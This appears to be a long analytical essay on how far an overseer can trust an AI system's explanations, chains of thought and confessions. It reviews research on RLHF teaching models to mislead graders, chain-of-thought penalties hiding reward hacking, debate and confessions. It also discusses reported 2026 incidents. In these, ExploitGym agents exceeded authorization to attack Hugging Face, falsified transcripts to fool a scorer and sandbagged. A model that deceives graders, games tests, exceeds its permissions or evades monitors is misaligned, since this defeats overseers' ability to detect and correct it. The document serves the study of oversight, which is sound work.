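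*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open whether explanations that are faithful when a model has no reason to mislead would stay faithful when it does. To see how this could affect an overseer, suppose that METR's published error rates hold for nine misbehaving runs in ten, and that the tenth comes from a model whose reasoning the detector can't distinguish from innocent reasoning. The likelihood ratio of a flag falls only from 26 to about 24. The likelihood ratio of no flag weakens from 1/137 to about 1/9, because most of the misconduct the detector misses now comes from that model. A flag would still be a good reason to investigate, but a clean chain of thought would be much weaker evidence of innocence than the published rates suggest.

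## Experiments that make false explanations easier or harder to produce

How often a bad answer comes with a convincing explanation depends on what the developer rewarded during training and on whether anyone else can reply to the system. Researchers have varied both. In each of their experiments, the most important figure for an overseer is the share of wrong or dishonest answers whose explanations she accepts, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

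### Saying what the overseer would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the basic worry with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for a person to follow. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos would look good only because a thief had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the system must have worked out that the swap or tampering would happen, so the overseer would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

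She could train it to answer on simple cases in which she knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues describe two things it might learn. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out about the diamond into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. Both give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, so the training data can't distinguish them. They differ only when the video misleads people, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. For an overseer who has already watched the video, the human simulator's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.

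Mistakes in the training data make this worse. If people label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong, training would favor a human simulator, which can match all 10,000 labels, over a direct translator, which disagrees with 20 of them.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a possible fix that rewards answers for varying with the system's internal state, because a simple human simulator would ignore that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary without being any more truthful.

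Christiano and colleagues claimed only that their simple training method didn't ensure that training would avoid producing a human simulator, not that it would produce one.

### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train chatbots on people's opinions. People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

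The study used two small open models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

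| Task | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved | Highest possible likelihood ratio of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated as if evaluators approved every correct answer, so the true ratios were lower. In the first row, evaluators made more errors after RLHF than they would have by guessing at random. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three setups, although the models' accuracy barely improved.

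Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed its errors. After training, it argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The programming model learned to write incorrect programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the evaluator rejected the program from before training, which passed 58% of the benchmark's own tests, but accepted the one from after training, which passed only 27%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes.

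These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the story questions never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only short extracts, from which it couldn't have worked out the answers to about 86% to 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They saw no reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes at the expense of accuracy.

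The correction is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They include a reply from Wen's side that real evaluators often have limited information too. They accept that optimizing for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but argue that the original experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in normal training.

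The flawed experiment is still a good example of a situation where neither the model nor its grader has the means to find the right answer, so the model can improve only by sounding right. When the full story was available, giving correct answers became a good way to earn reward. An overseer should therefore worry most about training for approval on questions that neither the model nor its raters could answer.

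More recent work shows that a model can also learn to fool a grader that has all the information it needs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. Its reward came from a smaller Gemini model, which read each solution and voted on whether the final answer was right. At first the two models were about equally good at the problems, but the one in training soon became better. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the smaller model's verdicts became less related to whether the answers were right. The grader was a model, so the size of the effect on human graders remains uncertain.

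### Penalizing bad reasoning

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalizing a model in training when its chain of thought shows plans to cheat can remove the traces of bad behavior from the reasoning without removing the behavior. The same problem applies to any monitoring tool. As ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* explains, training against such a tool selects for honest models, but also for dishonest ones that evade it.

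Which of these effects is larger depends on how much reward cheating earns. For example, a model might work honestly in 80 runs out of 100, cheat and write about it in 18, and cheat without writing about it in 2. A penalty eliminates the 18. If honest work and silent cheating earn the same reward, their ratio stays at 80 to 2, so cheating falls from 20% of runs to 2.4%.

The result is much worse if silent cheating earns more reward than honest work. For example, if each round of training doubles the odds of silent cheating relative to honest work, the model cheats in 44% of runs after five rounds. Before the penalty, only 10% of cheating runs had innocent-looking reasoning. Now all of them do, so the overseer sees no suspicious reasoning even though cheating has more than doubled.

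The example assumes that the model can cheat without writing about it. METR's work on clues suggests that this is easier when the model is responding to a simple influence, such as a bias toward pleasing the user, than when the cheating takes many steps to work out.

### Adding an opponent

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. They hypothesized that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If so, a false explanation that would convince the judge on its own should be less convincing when a capable opponent can point out its flaws.

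In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds and could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. In a second condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

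| What the judge had | Model judges' accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

If judges accepted wrong answers as often as they rejected right ones, a human judge's verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 7 after a debate and about 3.5 after a consultancy.

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 drafts and keeping the one rated highest by a model without access to the story. With the lone consultant, extra drafts helped wrong answers more than right ones and judges became less accurate, as an earlier calculation suggested would happen. In debates, judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because both sides' arguments improved but the side with the right answer gained more.

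The design favored debate in two ways. Since the judge couldn't see the story, an opponent could help just by quoting a passage the other side had left out. Also, a model that must defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen may be a poor stand-in for an ordinary AI adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) raises both problems in its discussion of earlier work and reports an experiment designed to avoid them.

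Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the information the debaters had. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, whichever it thought right, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of the five debater-judge pairs tested, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right ones about as often as before. If a judge accepted 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, its acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 3. If it accepted only 21% of wrong ones, the ratio would rise to 4.3.

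In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution less often after receiving its critique. The judge summarized the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony, when it should have tested it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on her own critic and judge, an overseer can easily find out whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks solutions less often after a critique. Elasky and colleagues also found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit and that later rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

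### Human judges in the newest debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people and a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate, and chose again.

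Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Human accuracy rose by 6.9% after debates and fell by 1.3% after consultancies.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still low, corresponding to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and in a group that size, 57.6% is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment is stronger evidence that debate corrects some mistaken beliefs than it is that people who read a debate can be trusted to pick the right side. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, although the increase was not statistically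 significant.

Several judges did better than one. When people voted and the researchers weighted the votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less dependable. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong answer, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave in more often.

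Results for AI judges were mixed. When the judges were not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Weaker judges may also need a less adversarial format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. With one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% better with debate.

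### Arguments too tangled to refute

Irving's hypothesis assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. A dishonest debater might prevent this by arguing for a false claim in a hundred steps, with one wrong step that neither debater can identify. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. She could make the same objection to a long argument for a true claim, so the judge learns little from it.

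Spot checks don't help much either. If the judge picks one step at random and finds it sound, the likelihood ratio in favor of the argument is only 1.01, because she would find a sound step 99% of the time even if the argument were false. She would have to check 90 of the 100 steps to reach a ratio of 10.

Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a theoretical debate protocol meant to reduce it, in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be right and doesn't have to find the wrong one. The debates that Khan, Elasky and Carro ran were simpler and had only a few short rounds, which leaves less room for such arguments.

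Training can teach a critic to mislead, but adding one helped in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment. They rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as they were at the start, whereas they got worse without it. The trained model's best accuracy was also slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and it lasted through much more training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

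But this worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long text. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge's biases unless something restrains it. They report that Wells and colleagues found a critic exploiting the judge with spurious objections in a similar experiment.

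### Training for a checker

A developer can also train a system to write explanations that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct. The prover earned reward when the verifier accepted its correct solutions in a "helpful" role or its incorrect solutions in a "sneaky" role. The researchers repeated this in rounds, so the verifier kept seeing new attempts to fool it.

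The verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate with the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the checker. They became less accurate with the sneaky prover's solutions.

The value of an explanation written this way therefore depends on which role produced it. Suppose that before training, people accept 75% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, which gives acceptance a likelihood ratio of 1.9. After training, they might accept 85% of the helpful prover's right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones, raising the ratio to 2.8. But if they accept 60% of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, the ratio is only 1.4 when errors come from that role. A developer would release the helpful prover, and its clearer solutions would make honest mistakes easier to spot. The training gives much less protection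 if the released model sometimes has a reason to behave like the sneaky prover, because it was trained in that role too.

In ordinary use, an overseer rarely has a debate to watch. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that she usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer, like a judge with a single consultant. It proposes that she accept the answer only after a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes a false claim and another on how often she carries it out wrongly.

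Several crude checks together can provide strong evidence. If a check passes at most 30% of false claims and the overseer makes a mistake in at most 5% of checks, a false claim passes three checks at most 4.3% of the time. A true claim passes all three at least 86% of the time, so passing them has a likelihood ratio of about 20. This calculation requires both limits to hold in every round, whatever happened in the earlier ones. They might not hold if the model could get information about which checks were coming.

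### A separate reward for admitting it

A system may be able to report a fault that an opponent would otherwise have to find. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one way to make it do so. After the model answers, it receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

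*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if a model could fool the grader of its confessions as well as the grader of its task, honesty would be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In its example, an honest attempt at a difficult programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favors the trick. Denying the trick in the confession might also work 50% of the time. But the model can easily show the grader what it did, so admitting the trick should succeed more often, and training favors the admission.

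If a denial fools the grader with probability x and the grader accepts a true admission with probability y, honesty is the better strategy when y is greater than x. The grader can be quite inaccurate as long as verifying an admission is easier than faking a denial.

In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak model to grade both answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training continued, the grader caught fewer of these failures in the letters, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. Once the model had pointed to the miscounted sentence, even a weak grader could confirm the error.

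A false word count is easier to point to than a motive. In tests for sandbagging, the model read that its developer wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After confession training, its confessions on these tests appeared to get worse. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. They regard these as borderline cases. The difference matters to an overseer because a confession can accurately report what the model did and still leave out why.

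### What the 4.4% means

OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the probability of the model "not complying with instructions and then not confessing" is 4.4%. As worded, this is a joint rate, the share of all runs in which the model misbehaved and didn't confess. An overseer needs the conditional rate, the share of misbehaving runs in which the model didn't confess. Calculating it requires dividing 4.4% by the misbehavior rate, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give.

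The table shows how much depends on it, assuming that the model falsely confesses in 5% of the runs in which it behaved well.

| Runs in which the model misbehaved | Misbehaving runs with no confession | Likelihood ratio of no confession |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | about 1/11 |
| 20% | 22% | about 1/4 |
| 10% | 44% | about 1/2 |

OpenAI says the model is very likely to confess when it misbehaves, and tests designed to provoke misbehavior probably succeeded often, so the first row may be closest to the truth. Even so, the 4.4% is easy to misread. *Split Personality Training* (2026), for example, describes the result as a low "false negative rate", which normally means the conditional rate.

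OpenAI found that when models failed to confess an error, the cause was almost always genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't detect its mistake. This is reassuring about honesty, but it means an overseer can't rely on confessions to reveal errors the model missed.

Suppose a model confesses to 95% of its deliberate shortcuts but reports only 20% of its unnoticed errors, and again makes false confessions 5% of the time. Before reading the model's report, the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance of a deliberate shortcut and a 10% chance of an unnoticed error. If the model reports no problem, the chance of a shortcut drops to 0.6%, but the chance of an unnoticed error drops only to 9.5%.

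Confessions also cover only what the overseer asks about. Barak and colleagues note that a chain of thought can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for, while a confession follows a fixed format. In their trials of OpenAI's monitorability tests, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests concern the influence of hints, which the confession training wasn't designed to reveal. However, confessions still worked when the model answered without any chain of thought.

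The method also depends on the developer keeping its promise not to penalize the misbehavior a model confesses to. If the developer broke that promise, confessing would no longer be the easiest route to reward, and confessions could stop revealing misbehavior, as reasoning can when it is penalized. *Split Personality Training* proposes separating the honest reporter from the main model more strictly. It puts the reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the main model writes its answer, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behavior.

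### The four changes compared

All four changes affect how often a bad system gives a good explanation, mainly because they change who gains when it does.

| Change | Who gains when a bad answer gets a good explanation | How often such explanations get past the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval | The model, which earns the same reward as for a right answer | More often: from 30–47% to 48–70% in Wen and colleagues' experiment, whose size of effect is doubtful |
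| Penalizing bad reasoning | The model, which avoids the penalty | More often, if the behavior pays and the model can do it without writing about it |
| Adding an opponent or checker | The model, unless the opponent or checker catches the error | Less often: by 7–10 points in three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs, and not at all in two |
| Separate reward for admission | The model keeps its first reward but loses the reward for confessing | Less often for misconduct the model knows about; OpenAI gives no conditional rate |

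The figures come from different tasks, so they can't rank the methods precisely. The evidence for using an opponent is the most direct, since Elasky and colleagues measured the change in accepted wrong answers and others have found gains with human judges. Confessions could have a larger effect on deliberate misconduct, but the evidence is a small trial by the company that developed the method.

An overseer may receive several texts from the same model, each shaped by different pressures among these. Training may have rewarded the final answer for winning approval, used a separate grader to reward the confession for honesty, and left the chain of thought ungraded. The overseer shouldn't give these texts equal weight just because they came from the same model. In OpenAI's example, the model labelled a sentence in its letter as having 12 words, then wrote in its confession that the sentence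 didn't appear to have 12.

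## Reports on released models and real incidents

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which answers were wrong or which hint they had planted, so they could count how often an explanation misled its reader. An overseer investigating a real incident doesn't know these things. There may be only one incident of its kind, the developer usually holds the records and runs the measurements, and nobody knows how often the same behavior goes unnoticed. So the overseer can rarely calculate a likelihood ratio, but she can still ask which competing accounts of the incident the AI's explanation makes less likely.

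### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a target program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

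Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish why. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. (An agent's "motive" here is the goal that best accounts for what it did.)

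The agents' reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They had worked out how to generate the secret strings within hours of setting up their main message board, more than two days before the attack. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Many had tasks that nobody could solve using that flaw. OpenAI wasn't actually running this check, and the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the strings.

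Without the agents' reasoning, an investigator would struggle to explain why they kept working for days when they could already produce the answers. Their actions also fit their stated aim. They warned newcomers not to look at the strings, and some risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something about the scorer. An agent that only wanted answers would have had little reason to do either.

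Counting the stated motives is less informative. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

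One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is strong evidence that it knew the attack was not an authorized part of the test, since an agent that believed it had permission would be unlikely to write this. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended, and found no agent that concluded the attack was allowed.

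However, the ethical concerns an agent stated poorly predicted what it did next. One agent refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely stopped the others. An agent that played a leading part in the attack vetoed another agent's proposal to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset. It objected that this was social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security.

The reasoning is much weaker evidence against a third account, that many agents joined mainly because others had. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly took part, often without a clear idea of how it would help them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The board was full of talk about the scorer, so an agent that was just copying others would probably have mentioned the scorer too. Going along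 with others, like flattering a user, also takes little reasoning, so it may not show up in the text.

The best test would be to put the same model in the same position with no other agents attacking, and see what it did. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

### Whether the agents were hiding from people

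At least 20% of the agents studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. Whenever they saw an agent reason about altering its transcript, its stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. An attempt to deceive the people in charge would be more worrying, but they found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid detection by people.

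The agents wrote freely about cheating and seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. They had no apparent motive to censor it, so the lack of any mention of deceiving people is fairly informative. It isn't conclusive, because a model needs very little reasoning to choose a misleading description, and one agent sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding one.

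The investigators also had to rely on AI to search the transcripts, many of which were millions of words long or close to it. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and its account of the malicious code change didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. Its search for falsified entries missed several, including some by the agent that had started the main message board.

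Finding nothing is less reassuring when the search is poor. Suppose an investigator thinks it 20% likely that an agent meant to deceive people, and that such an agent would reveal that intent in its reasoning nine times in ten. If her search catches every such passage, finding none should lower her estimate to about 2%. If it catches half, her estimate should drop only to 12%. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of Sol lying to them, but they say they can't rule it out.

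They had a better check on whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. An overseer needs this kind of check before she can treat missing records as unimportant.

The terms of the investigation left other questions open. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it limited the raw quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say they note any removal that was important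 to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that wanting companies to allow future investigations affected some of their drafting decisions.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to the narrow scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, to OpenAI's power over the text, and to the use of a model that had taken part. These are fair reasons not to treat the report's omissions as strong evidence. They are weaker reasons to doubt its admissions, since OpenAI had no obvious interest in readers learning that its agents knew they were exceeding their instructions.

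OpenAI gave a similar motive in its own report, saying that the models acted as they did because they were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agreement between the two reports adds little support for that motive, because both drew on OpenAI's records and the outside investigation partly informed OpenAI's report. A critic points out in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, so its readers have to rely on OpenAI's word for the motive. The other report includes some of the evidence for readers to examine.

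The 1,300 transcripts are also closer to one case than to 1,300 independent ones, because nearly all came from one model and the agents influenced each other. The investigators obtained most of them by searching the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched for those that had used the message board. The transcripts can show what these agents were trying to do, but not how often agents in general behave this way.

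### When a model can choose what its reasoning says

The July transcripts were useful because the agents wrote openly. If a model could act on incriminating thoughts without writing them in its reasoning, investigators would have much less evidence.

In March 2026, AI models still seemed far from being able to control their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. The frontier models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a wider range for the accompanying study, up to 36.1%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction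 but kept breaking it.

Models had less control over their reasoning when they reasoned for longer. In one small model, further reinforcement learning cut the control score to less than a tenth of what it had been. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control slightly. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time. But it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, so it proposed to keep measuring it as an early warning.

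OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the system card's headline figures for control were 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the same card as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

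The control score does not measure how often Astra hides misconduct, because a model may be good at writing in lowercase but bad at planning something harmful without mentioning it, or the reverse. OpenAI tested this more directly by telling Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could avoid detection while deliberately underperforming on evaluations, and sometimes while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits METR's earlier finding that models had to write out the clues that took work to use.

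Because OpenAI told Astra to evade, these tests show what it can do, not what it tends to do. The July agents apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, even while falsifying records of their actions. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior.

Even if Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol, an overseer may have more reason to doubt a clean chain of thought from Astra. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 2% of runs, and its reasoning looks innocent in a tenth of those. A newer model misbehaves in 1% of runs, but its reasoning looks innocent in half of those. If well-behaved runs always look innocent, the chance that a run with clean reasoning involved misbehavior is about 0.2% for the older model and 0.5% for the newer one. These figures are invented,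 and nobody has published the real ones.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison of flags. If the monitor depended partly on the models' reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags because it behaved better, because it wrote less that the monitor could catch, or both. Flags based only on a model's actions would avoid this problem. In a 9 September correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the results alongside the limits of monitoring.

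An incriminating passage is still strong evidence, but the absence of one is less reassuring. OpenAI therefore says it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

### Seven hundred mathematics papers

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. The question is whether the answers are right. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some of those without them might contain errors.

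When there is a Lean proof, a reader mainly has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Otherwise, she can rely only on the written argument and OpenAI's decision to publish it.

The number of attempts makes the difference larger. Suppose the model correctly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems, and produced a wrong proof that got past OpenAI's selection for 3% of the other 3,700. Then 111 of the 411 selected results, or 27%, would be wrong, even though the system seldom gives a convincing wrong proof. A Lean check would remove nearly all of the wrong results. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the number of problems, because readers couldn't make this estimate from the successes alone.

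OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

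The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because it depends on how many manuscripts anyone had checked in a day and how closely. Much of that checking wasn't independent. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, though Mint also mentions errors that researchers identified. By mid-October, outside mathematicians had not confirmed the main claims, and reviewing major results can take months or years.

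OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the panel has not endorsed the findings. The panel's involvement is evidence that OpenAI took advice on how to publish, but little evidence of whether any particular theorem is true.

OpenAI also gave a weaker assurance in October than in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said in August that the company had helped to formalize the proofs in Lean and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". In October the company promised only to correct mistakes and withdraw manuscripts it couldn't fix.

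OpenAI's track record supports treating the two kinds of claim differently. In October 2025, its researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then withdrew the claim after learning that the model had found solutions already in the literature (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Some of the company's First Proof submissions of February 2026 also had problems, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, and they involved different models.

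The quality of a model's writing is weak evidence of whether its proof is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the model's paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Rejecting such a paper from a human author would usually be sensible, but a model may explain a correct proof badly, so a reader who rejects its unreadable papers could be rejecting true theorems.

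The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the paper "a serious hallucination". That verdict is also hard to use without knowing how often Sol says the same about a correct proof of a surprising theorem. She could test this by showing Sol the manuscripts that have Lean proofs, with the Lean code removed, and counting how many it rejects.
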